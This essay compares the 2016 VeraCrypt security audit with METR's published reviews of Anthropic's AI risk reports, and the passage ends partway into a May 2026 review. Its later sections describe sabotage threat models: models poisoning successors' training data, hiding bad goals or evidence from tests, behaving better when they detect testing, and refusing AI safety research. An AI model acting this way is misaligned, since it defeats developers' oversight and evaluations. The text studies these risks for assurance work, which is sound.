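# Independent Audits of Open-Source Security Software as a Model for Auditing AI Safety Claims

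## What an audit is, and what AI developers claim about safety

In a security audit, people who did not write a piece of software examine it and produce a written report on the weaknesses they find. Audits of open-source software have a fairly settled form. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a US non-profit, raises money for these audits and manages them. In 2016 it had the French security firm Quarkslab examine VeraCrypt, a free program that encrypts disks. Quarkslab's *VeraCrypt 1.18 Security Assessment* (2016) came out on the same day as a new version of VeraCrypt that fixed most of the problems identified in the report.

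Companies that build large AI models now publish claims about how dangerous those models are, usually saying that the danger is small. Outsiders have started to check some of these claims, but nobody has settled how they should do this, who should hire them, or what they should be allowed to publish. Audits of open-source security software are an obvious model to try.

### Readable code and code that somebody has read

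Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. Most companies keep theirs private, but open-source developers publish it under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the program. The licence matters as much as the code. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) begins its commentary with "Open source doesn't just mean access to the source code", and its first criterion is that the licence may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger package.

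Anyone can inspect open-source code for security flaws without permission, but that does not mean anyone has. VeraCrypt grew out of an older program, TrueCrypt, whose source code was also public. People used TrueCrypt to encrypt their disks for years before the Open Crypto Audit Project commissioned a proper audit. Schneier on Security's *TrueCrypt Security Audit Completed* (2015) reports the conclusion of Matthew Green, the cryptographer who led the project, that the audit found no evidence of deliberate backdoors and no severe design flaws that would make the program insecure in most instances, but did find some glitches and incautious programming.

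One of the flaws is a good example of how public code can go unchecked. TrueCrypt's programmers had copied a decompression routine from a public software library and never added the library's later bug fixes. Anyone could have compared the two versions, but the people who reported the problem were auditors whom the project had hired. Quarkslab later judged that these bugs had posed little real threat. The auditors also missed a flaw in TrueCrypt's Windows driver that let an attacker gain extra privileges on the machine. The security researcher James Forshaw found it just after the audit.

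### The parts of an audit

An audit is an examination of a stated object or claim by outsiders, who work within a stated scope and write a report. The developer made the thing being examined, the auditor examines it, and the commissioner orders the audit and chooses the auditor. Developers often commission audits of their own products, but others can too, and the funder may be neither the developer nor the commissioner. For VeraCrypt, OSTIF was the commissioner, Quarkslab the auditor and the company IDRIX the developer.

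The scope is what the auditor agreed to examine and what it left out. Quarkslab stated both in its audit of VeraCrypt. It checked whether VeraCrypt had fixed the known flaws from TrueCrypt, then examined the features VeraCrypt had added. It did not examine the Mac and Linux versions, and it agreed with VeraCrypt's main developer to skip a diagnostic tool. The audit therefore gives less assurance to someone who runs VeraCrypt on a Mac.

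A finding is one problem described in the audit report, usually with a severity rating and a recommendation. For example, Quarkslab found that VeraCrypt offered an old cipher that was unsuitable for encrypting disks, and recommended removing it. A finding this specific allows the developer to act on it and outsiders to check later whether the developer did.

Some writers on AI want a narrower definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves its title term for rigorous third-party work "based on deep, secure access to non-public information", and concludes that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Yet it also counts one existing outside review among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, meaning the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. The looser definition works better for a comparison with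 open-source software, because how much an auditor has to see is one of the things in dispute, and it seems a mistake to settle that by definition.

Several other practices get confused with audits. One is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. It can run for years and attract people audit firms would never think of hiring. But nobody has to examine any particular part of the system, so when no reports come in, the developer cannot tell whether the system is sound or nobody tried very hard.

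Certifying a product or an organisation means judging that it meets a standard, so certification requires a standard worth meeting. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. The situation has not changed much since. Brundage and colleagues still described standards in the field as nascent, though evolving quickly.

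A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks, usually marked automatically. Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, but someone still has to argue from the score to how dangerous the model is. The AI Security Institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. Developers face the same difficulty. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic announced that it would retire one automated biology test because it increasingly doubted that the scores were a meaningful guide to what would work in a laboratory.

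Developers also run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out in its report on third-party assessments that internal teams have the advantage of knowing their systems and how they built them. But the company running the tests also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outsider is free of that pressure but often sees too little to judge the risk.

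Not all work by outside assessors is an audit. The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party work by its purpose. Assessors may confirm a developer's tests and reasoning, test the same claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The first two can be audits if they have a stated scope and end in a report, but the third is closer to contracting.

### What AI developers publish

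"Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues include models no more than a year behind the best. The companies that build frontier models publish several kinds of documents about safety. Those of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, serve as examples here.

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company names the severe harms it is worried about, sets thresholds for the capabilities that would make those harms more likely, and commits to precautions for models that cross a threshold. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. The current one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It has sections on redactions (the removal of passages from the public version of a report) and on the selection of external reviewers, so Anthropic has written the rules for its own outside review and can change them.

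A system card accompanies the release of a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre that studied how verifiable system cards are, describes them as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than two hundred pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to spreadsheet work. In it, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside testers contributed some.

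A risk report is a document in which a developer argues, with evidence, how large the risks from its models are. It covers all of the company's models at a given date, whereas a system card covers one release. Anthropic introduced its February 2026 report as an evaluation of the catastrophic risk from its systems, given their capabilities and the measures in place to contain them. The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, has a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument in that section on eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the company has thought of the threats that matter. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise when they are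 being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

This layout helps auditors because they can check the evidence for each claim separately. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this kind of work. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks.

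A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, or the developer's own practice, keeps a given risk below a given level. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, states that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". "Low" is a word on a scale, with no number attached. The claim rests on the August risk report, so checking it requires examining both the report's argument and the model. Until August the rating was "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests. The claim is therefore about how much the company knows as well as about the models.

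It also covers things that customers cannot use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it. The misalignment section of the August report also covers that model.

### Closed and open-weight models

The core of a trained AI model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, so outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms, generally by sending it text over the internet and reading the output. These terms can differ between outsiders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against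 misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can run it on private machines, test it for as long as the budget allows, and be sure that nobody has altered it in the meantime. But open weights give an outsider less than open-source software does. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private. More importantly, nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, so even an auditor with the complete file has to rely mostly on experiments. Brundage and colleagues limited their proposal to closed models, on the grounds that open ones raise different problems of access and safeguards.

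### The VeraCrypt model, and the question

Five features of the VeraCrypt audit are candidates for copying.

1. The money and the choice of auditor came from outside. OSTIF paid for the work and engaged Quarkslab. IDRIX did neither.
2. The object stayed fixed. Quarkslab examined version 1.18 and printed a digital fingerprint of each source archive, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone can confirm they hold the same one.
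3. The auditors had full access to the source code within their scope, and needed no special permission, since everybody else had it too.
4. The report is public, with the individual findings in it.
5. Fixes arrived before or alongside publication. OSTIF held the results back until the developers were confident of their repairs, and OSTIF's *The VeraCrypt Audit Results* appeared together with version 1.19, which fixed the "vast majority" of the problems. This is a form of coordinated disclosure: the auditor tells the developer about a flaw first, and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed.

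Which of these carry over when the object is a closed AI model, or a developer's claim about one?

These features may partly depend on one another. The open-source licence gave OSTIF and Quarkslab access to VeraCrypt's code, so they could in principle have audited it without IDRIX's approval. An auditor of a closed model has to ask the developer for access, and the developer can attach conditions. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. If so, an audit without free access could also lose several of the other features, unless a contract or a law protects them as the licence did for VeraCrypt.

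Fixing what an audit finds is a separate difficulty, which better access would not remove. IDRIX could delete a bad cipher and ship a new version. By contrast, when a reviewer finds that the evidence does not support the word "low", an AI developer might change the model, tighten the safeguards, gather more evidence or change the word, and it isn't obvious which of these should count as a fix.

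## The VeraCrypt audit of 2016

The people who planned VeraCrypt's 2016 audit started from the earlier audit of TrueCrypt, which shaped much of what Quarkslab examined. Most of the problems that VeraCrypt's developer left unfixed afterward were already in the TrueCrypt audit reports.

### The TrueCrypt audits

TrueCrypt first appeared in 2004, and its developers never gave their names. Their anonymity started to bother people in 2013, when Edward Snowden's release of US National Security Agency documents raised doubts about encryption software in general. Late that year Matthew Green asked the public to pay for a full audit of TrueCrypt. By the next day the appeal had raised more than $16,000, including $10,000 from one security firm in Atlanta, according to Information Security Buzz. Green thought this was not quite enough for a serious audit.

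Green's Open Crypto Audit Project split the work into two phases. The security firm iSEC Partners carried out the first and reported in 2014. It found 11 issues, none of high severity. Four were medium, three low and four informational, a label for weaknesses that do little or no direct harm. Most of the 11 issues concerned TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which runs with the operating system's own privileges.

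In May 2014 the developers abandoned TrueCrypt and posted a notice saying that it was not secure to use because it might contain unfixed security issues. Nobody outside the team knows which issues they meant. Their exit also disrupted the plans for phase two, as Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Truecrypt report*. The project had planned a crowdsourced audit led by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek. The organisers now had to consider whether an abandoned program was still worth auditing, or whether they should spend the money on its forks, the new programs that other developers were building from the same code.

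In the end they stuck with TrueCrypt and hired professionals again. A team at NCC Group, iSEC's parent company, reviewed the cryptography, including the ciphers, the random number generator and the way TrueCrypt turned a password into a key. In 2015 it reported four issues, rating two high and one low and leaving one unrated. The two high-rated issues were that the routine for collecting random numbers could fail without warning in unusual situations, and that TrueCrypt's implementation of AES, the standard cipher, might leak information through the time its calculations took.

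Green's overall verdict was reassuring, but in September 2015 James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero reported two flaws in the Windows driver that the audit had missed (The Register, 2015). Mimoso (2016), in *Critical Vulnerabilities Uncovered in VeraCrypt Audit Patched*, described both as critical, but Quarkslab rated one High, because it let an ordinary user take full control of the computer, and the other Low.

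Scope does not explain why iSEC's skilled, paid auditors missed the serious problem. It was in the same source file where they had found at least three others, and Quarkslab considered its origin "very simple".

Nobody was left to repair TrueCrypt, but its code was public, so others could continue developing it. VeraCrypt's *Release Notes* (2026) list fixes for both flaws on 26 September 2015. The fix for the serious flaw caused side effects in Windows, so a modified version followed 11 days later.

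Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published another examination of TrueCrypt that November. According to Paderborn University's *Releasing our in-depth Security Analysis of TrueCrypt* (2015), a research group there and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (Fraunhofer SIT) spent about six months on it. Threatpost's *German Government Audits TrueCrypt* reported their view that the program might be safer than previous audits suggested, at least for data on a disk that is not in use. Fraunhofer SIT's *TrueCrypt is safer than expected* added that TrueCrypt could not really protect data while the computer was running. Quarkslab reviewed the study a year later and wrote that its explanation of one bug "feels like a complete nonsense".

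### How the audit came about

Mounir Idrassi, VeraCrypt's lead developer, welcomed an audit. He told Threatpost in August 2016 that users had been asking for one for two years, and that he had always replied that he couldn't organise it without outside help. On 1 August, OSTIF announced that it had organised an audit with donations from the search company DuckDuckGo and the VPN provider VikingVPN. OSTIF said it chose Quarkslab partly because the firm's staff were strong in both security auditing and cryptography. OSTIF also hoped to set up a bug bounty for VeraCrypt and pay for research and development.

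Derek Zimmer, OSTIF's president, told Threatpost that budget constraints limited the audit to 30 days. Since others had already audited TrueCrypt, he could tell Quarkslab to concentrate on code that had changed since then, which made the job shorter and cheaper. Fred Raynal, Quarkslab's chief executive, planned to follow a French government scheme for security assessments that generally takes 30 to 35 days, and said the funding allowed for an assessment of that type. Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, a security researcher, and Marion Videau, a cryptographer, carried out the audit, spending 32 person-days on it in total.

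Idrassi brought a VeraCrypt release forward so that Quarkslab could examine its most important new feature. The feature encrypted the system disk on computers with UEFI, the modern replacement for the old BIOS start-up software, and he considered it by far the most important addition since TrueCrypt. Version 1.18a is dated 17 August in VeraCrypt's release notes, one day after the audit began. The auditors therefore examined the riskiest new code when it had only just been released, but it had no documentation of its architecture or of how to compile it, and Idrassi himself regarded it as much less mature than the rest.

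At the start of the audit, OSTIF posted a notice that four emails between the parties had disappeared, and suggested that outsiders were trying to listen in or interfere. Raynal told Threatpost that the notice was a mistake, and that he was fairly sure the cause on his side was a fault in his computer's mail software.

Quarkslab printed a change log in its report, so the timetable is public.

| Date in 2016 | Step |
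|---|---|
| 16 August | Quarkslab begins work |
| 9 September | First draft goes to VeraCrypt |
| 14 September | Second draft goes to VeraCrypt; the study period ends |
| 30 September | Idrassi reviews the report |
| 5 October | Quarkslab delivers the report to OSTIF |
| 13 October | Zimmer reviews the report for OSTIF |
| 17 October | Publication, together with VeraCrypt 1.19 |

Idrassi, VeraCrypt's developer, had the first draft 38 days before the public saw the report. OSTIF, which commissioned the audit, had the report for the last 12 of those days, although it had announced in August that it would not see the results ahead of the public. This small departure matters less than the fact that Idrassi had reviewed the findings before OSTIF received them.

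### Scope

Quarkslab first checked 17 known flaws in TrueCrypt, the 15 from the Open Crypto Audit Project and Forshaw's two, and then turned to VeraCrypt's new features. Raynal said the main threat the auditors had in mind was an attacker who wants to read the encrypted disk of a lost or stolen laptop.

Quarkslab left out the Mac and Linux versions because the TrueCrypt audit had left them out. This was reasonable given the budget, but it meant that neither audit covered that code. When one auditor excludes something to save money, the next auditor can easily adopt the same exclusion.

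The diagnostic tool that Quarkslab and Idrassi agreed to skip configures the new UEFI boot loader, the small program that asks for the password before Windows starts. Quarkslab excluded it as a maintenance tool not meant for end users. The auditors still came across problems in it, which they reported privately to IDRIX and left out of the report. Readers therefore cannot tell how many there were, how bad they were, or whether anyone fixed them. This probably did little harm, since few people would run the tool, but it is an exception to the audit's practice of making its findings public.

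Quarkslab openly reported smaller gaps in its audit. Some features of the boot loader were unfinished, so the auditors concentrated on the parts they could run without altering information accessible only after login. AES was the only cipher they checked for timing leaks. After recommending that VeraCrypt drop one cipher, they did not study its strength.

### Counting the findings

OSTIF announced 8 critical vulnerabilities, 3 medium ones, and 15 low or informational ones, for a total of 26. The list of recommendations at the end of Quarkslab's report has 27 entries.

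| Quarkslab's rating | First reported in this audit | Left over from earlier audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Informational | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 7 | 27 |

OSTIF's count of eight matches the number of High issues in the report only if it includes the AES timing issue. NCC Group had already reported that issue in 2015, so Quarkslab found seven new High issues. OSTIF's count of three medium issues would make sense if it rated the one unrated issue as medium, but its total would still be missing one minor finding.

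Quarkslab's highest severity rating was High, which OSTIF called "critical". In their own announcement, Bédrune and Videau (2016) applied "critical" to only one vulnerability, which was in the cryptography. The trade press mostly followed OSTIF. Help Net Security's *VeraCrypt security audit reveals many flaws, some already patched* repeated the count of eight critical vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *VeraCrypt Patches Vulnerabilities Following Audit* was closer to the auditors' account, reporting more than 25 flaws, including one critical one. Someone who read only OSTIF's summary would have thought worse of VeraCrypt than the auditors did.

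Quarkslab also rated most findings for difficulty, and all seven new High findings were rated high. This presumably refers to how hard the flaws are to exploit, not to fix, since one fix, deleting a cipher, is easy. The auditors' comments support this reading. They called the conditions for one of these attacks "quite unrealistic" and thought another problem unlikely to arise in practice.

The flaw Bédrune and Videau called critical was in how VeraCrypt used GOST 28147-89, a Soviet cipher from the 1970s. The cipher works on 64-bit blocks, but VeraCrypt's disk encryption method expects 128-bit blocks, so the program joined two small blocks to imitate a large one. Quarkslab showed that the usual security proofs do not cover this construction. An attacker who has a terabyte of data encrypted under one key has a 2⁻⁵³ chance of success (about one in nine quadrillion) against a proper 128-bit cipher,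 but a chance of 1 against the joined blocks. To keep the normal margin, a user could encrypt only about 512 bytes, roughly one paragraph of text.

Three of the other High findings concern the same old compression code. VeraCrypt contained a copy of a public library with a copyright notice that ended in 1998 and a flaw that had been publicly catalogued since 2002. It also used a Zip component with obvious bugs that could corrupt memory when someone checked a rescue disk. Quarkslab listed the library, the component and the memory corruption separately, but recommended the same fix, a different Zip component, for the last two. Another auditor might have reported the same code as one problem, which is one reason to be careful with counts of findings.

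The remaining three concerned passwords. The new boot loader did not clear a user's keystrokes from memory after login or always erase a newly changed password. VeraCrypt also let users slow down each password guess by an attacker, but an extremely large value for this setting could cause an arithmetic overflow and leave the user with far less protection than expected.

Five of the seven new High findings involve features introduced in version 1.18. Idrassi had predicted this, telling Threatpost that he expected no major findings except perhaps in the new boot loader. If he had kept to his original schedule, Quarkslab would have found fewer problems, and the same flaws would have reached users a little later without an audit.

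One of the minor findings concerned VeraCrypt's button for testing its ciphers, which displayed "Self-tests on all algorithms passed" if no test failed. Quarkslab discovered that users saw this message even though two of the new ciphers had no tests. When the auditors ran their own tests, using inputs with known correct outputs, they found a programming mistake in one of the two. It happened to do no harm because of how the rest of the program called that code.

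### What version 1.19 fixed

According to the release notes, version 1.19 removed the GOST cipher, one of two untested ciphers, and added tests for the other. It also replaced the faulty Zip component, cleared the keyboard buffer after login and closed several other leaks in the boot loader. These changes cover five of the seven new High findings and at least part of a sixth, the outdated compression library. The notes do not mention the arithmetic overflow, though Idrassi may have fixed it without listing it.

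Removing the cipher took longer than the notes for 1.19 suggest, because people had already encrypted disks with it and needed to read them. VeraCrypt did not drop the cipher completely until version 1.26.7, in October 2023, which could no longer open those disks.

The older flaws had a more mixed record. Of the 17 that Quarkslab checked, VeraCrypt's developers had fixed ten before the audit began, including both of Forshaw's, partly fixed one and left six. Quarkslab wrote that the developers had correctly fixed the vulnerabilities "that have been taken into account", with one minor exception, but they had not taken all of them into account. Mimoso misread this and reported that the audit had confirmed fixes for all of the project's findings except one minor issue.

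Three of the six stayed open because a repair would have meant redesigning part of the program:

- The AES timing issue, rated High, required a complete rewrite of the cipher code. Quarkslab pointed out that computers with built-in AES instructions were not affected, and that an attack on the start-up code made sense only where two virtual machines shared one physical machine.
- A function in the Windows driver let users learn things about files that they had no right to open. Repairing it would have changed how the program behaved. VeraCrypt had in fact made this slightly worse since TrueCrypt, by adding another way for information to leak.
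- The central encryption routine had no means of reporting an error, so if encryption failed, the program would write unencrypted data to the disk. iSEC had rated this only informational, but Quarkslab called the recommendation to redesign the routine "very relevant".

Two more problems remained unfixed because repairing either would have meant that existing encrypted disks no longer worked with the new version. The first involved keyfiles, ordinary files that serve as extra passwords for unlocking a VeraCrypt disk. The program mixed them into the key by a method that is not cryptographically sound. The second was that the header of an encrypted disk, which holds the information needed to open it, had a check against accidental damage but not against deliberate tampering. The consultancy Sogeti had reported both problems in 2008, and a second group complained about keyfiles in 2011. TrueCrypt's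 developers told that group that its attack was "invalid/bogus" because it assumed that an attacker already knew a secret.

Quarkslab sided with VeraCrypt's developers on the last of the six. Windows may copy sensitive data to the disk when a computer runs short of memory. iSEC had recommended changing the code; the developers had instead told users in the documentation to encrypt their system disk. Such a workaround protects only users who read the documentation, but Quarkslab thought it was the better solution. OSTIF gave the same general account in its announcement, archived at The Mail Archive, saying that some fixes were too complex and that the documentation offered workarounds.

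Fixes could also lead to new problems. iSEC had recommended that TrueCrypt do far more computation to turn a password into a key, so that guessing passwords would be slower. VeraCrypt raised the number of repetitions from between 1,000 and 2,000 to at least 200,000. Opening a disk then took too long, so the developers rewrote the routine to run twice as fast. Quarkslab found that the rewritten routine wrote data past the end of one storage area and into the next. This did no damage, but the auditors called such code "not acceptable" in such a critical function, and version 1.19 cleaned up the code. In the case of the partly fixed flaw, VeraCrypt had corrected the code that erased secret data from memory, but had then added code that could stop the program before it erased the data.

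### After the audit

More flaws inherited from TrueCrypt turned up later. In October 2018 VeraCrypt fixed one, reported by Tim Harrison, that exposed a few bytes of Windows' protected memory. It was a low-severity flaw, but every published audit of the code up to then had missed it.

*The secret TrueCrypt security audit*, by the German security researcher Hanno Böck, describes how BSI had two companies, Sirrix and Escrypt, audit TrueCrypt in 2010 and then kept the results to itself for nine years. The results came out because a user of FragDenStaat, a German freedom of information website, asked BSI what it knew about the program, and Böck followed up until he had what he hoped was the full set. BSI said that it had tried to tell TrueCrypt's developers but that they were not interested. It never told Idrassi, who learned of the audit from Böck. Some of the bugs were still in VeraCrypt, and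 Idrassi released fixes for several in December 2019.

One of those bugs, a memory error, affected the Linux and Mac versions, which neither the Open Crypto Audit Project nor Quarkslab had examined. BSI had paid for findings that would have filled this gap, but nobody could use them while the report was withheld. Böck did not find it plausible that the agency had held it back to give the flaws to the police or intelligence services, and blamed a habit of secrecy.

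BSI was eventually more open with its next study. In January 2020 it refused a request for its documents on VeraCrypt because they might contain weaknesses that would help attackers (FragDenStaat, 2020). OSTIF has a similar reason for holding back results until the developer has fixed the bugs. BSI also said that it expected to publish its study that summer, but the finished study, which Fraunhofer SIT carried out, is dated 30 November (BSI, 2020).

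Fraunhofer SIT's *VeraCrypt mit leichten Mängeln* ("VeraCrypt with slight defects", 2020) reported no serious security holes and no weaknesses in the encryption algorithms, but it criticized the programming. VeraCrypt's developers had not followed established practice for writing secure software, and the code was so hard to maintain that the researchers could not rule out serious errors in future. They recommended that the project use well-tested public libraries instead of writing its own cryptographic code. They thought VeraCrypt a good choice for private users, but advised companies to consider the project's long-term prospects before depending on it. Fraunhofer SIT told the main developer about the results before publication, and he had adopted some of the recommendations by the time they came out.

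Fraunhofer SIT noted that VeraCrypt had removed most of TrueCrypt's known cryptographic defects but still had its known code quality problems. Developers can fix individual findings, but a general complaint about how they write software is harder to act on, and it is harder for anyone else to confirm that it has been resolved.

VeraCrypt was still active in late 2026. In mid-January of that year, Microsoft terminated the account that Idrassi used to sign VeraCrypt's Windows driver. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft suspends VeraCrypt and WireGuard signing accounts blocking Windows updates*, he received only an automated message that his organisation had failed a verification check, with no option to appeal. Current versions of Windows accept only signed drivers, so he could write a fix but not deliver it to Windows users. 404 Media's *Microsoft Abruptly Terminates VeraCrypt Account,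 Halting Windows Updates* described future Windows updates as in doubt, but heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* later reported that a solution was in sight. A new version with many Windows changes came out on 9 June.

That version, released in June 2026, also added a form of Argon2 for turning passwords into keys, as an option for disks other than the system disk. iSEC had suggested in the first TrueCrypt audit, in 2014, that the program eventually adopt a newer method for this, and Quarkslab had named Argon2 as one of two good candidates.

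New code has continued to introduce new flaws. The June release fixed one that could reveal the existence of a hidden encrypted volume, introduced in version 1.26.6, long after Quarkslab's audit. The release of 24 October 2026 fixed several more, including some that could give an attacker extra privileges. The latest version, 1.26.31, dates from 2 November 2026. Quarkslab had already concluded in 2016 that a project as difficult as VeraCrypt needs regular evaluations.

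Part of the reason for leaving the two compatibility problems unfixed no longer applied after October 2023, when VeraCrypt stopped supporting TrueCrypt's disk format. A change would still affect disks that people have encrypted with VeraCrypt itself. The release notes up to November 2026 list no fix for either the keyfile method or the header check, 18 years after Sogeti reported the problems.

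## Published outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

In AI, the closest counterparts to the VeraCrypt audit are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, along with two larger assessments of its own. The reviews count as audits, but unlike Quarkslab, which looked for bugs in a program, METR looks for weak steps in an argument.

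METR splits a risk report into its main claims. For each claim, it judges whether the developer has given enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It records every disagreement as an "issue" and rates it minor, significant or critical. METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to change the report's conclusion, whereas Quarkslab's ratings reflected the harm a flaw could do. No issue in METR's first three reviews was rated critical.

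### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to writing a full case about misalignment once its models became capable enough. As practice, Anthropic wrote one early for models it had already released. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

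The report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide evidence of its actions during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

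METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October, the same day Anthropic published the report. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material METR saw: the report without redactions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from the company's tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal decision about how autonomous Opus 4 was. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

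METR asked to test those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled anyone, but these checks would not have prevented a developer from doing so.

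METR did uncover one mistake this way. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, but it is less reliable if training has shaped how it looks. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and published information on the subject in another model's system card.

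METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. The difference is probably loose wording, but these are separate ratings on Anthropic's scale.

METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have harmful tendencies that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. It thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. METR also thought some of the evidence did not support the claims Anthropic used it for. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was easy to trick with malicious instructions, which suggested a limit on how complex a plan it could carry out. METR thought the two had little to do with each other. Anthropic also relied on having found no worrying incidents, and METR advised it to put more effort into looking for and recording them.

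Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which Quarkslab did not have to do because VeraCrypt's code was already public. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic trains its models and how the models differ. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance. Only the details about computation and the differences between models mattered to METR's conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note saying it had shared this information with METR.

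METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication, but it made no changes. By then Anthropic had already revised its own report in response to earlier drafts of the review, and the number of significant issues had fallen from six to three and minor issues from 17 to nine. Readers can see these totals, but not most of the issues that METR dropped.

Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They chose to publish with some disagreements unresolved rather than wait for consensus. They also said the drafting and the reviews had led to changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

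### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March. METR then updated its review and published both versions on 12 March.

The later version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant issues and six minor ones because Anthropic revised its report. This time METR lists each of them in an appendix. METR recommends reading the earlier version because it covers the report as METR first received it. Quarkslab's report likewise described flaws that VeraCrypt had already fixed by the day of publication, so readers could see both what the developer had got wrong and what it had fixed.

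METR's reviewers saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and a draft of the internal review. They also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They agreed with the overall rating but found "several subclaims which are weak without more analysis and experimentation". METR agreed with three of the four general claims on which Anthropic had based its case. It said it was "uncertain" about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

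METR had two main objections. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, and Anthropic had not studied this closely enough to rule it out. The report also contained little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and most of that evidence came from a small survey of employees.

METR wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion without evidence from outside the report, namely that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Relying on this record is reasonable, but outsiders would have no such record for a model that the public isn't using, such as one Anthropic keeps for internal use.

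Private answers also settled some of the issues. For instance, METR had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew the issue. Readers of the review learn that an explanation exists but not what it is. In an audit of public code, a reader who doubted the auditor could check the code.

METR thought that none of the five redactions hid anything that would significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. However, it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could release part of another. METR also reworded its description of one minor issue in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

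The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to let the company redact a review but not block its publication.

### The automated research review, May 2026

METR's most critical review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI takes over research and development and greatly speeds up dangerous advances. Anthropic rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so was far from automating research in general.

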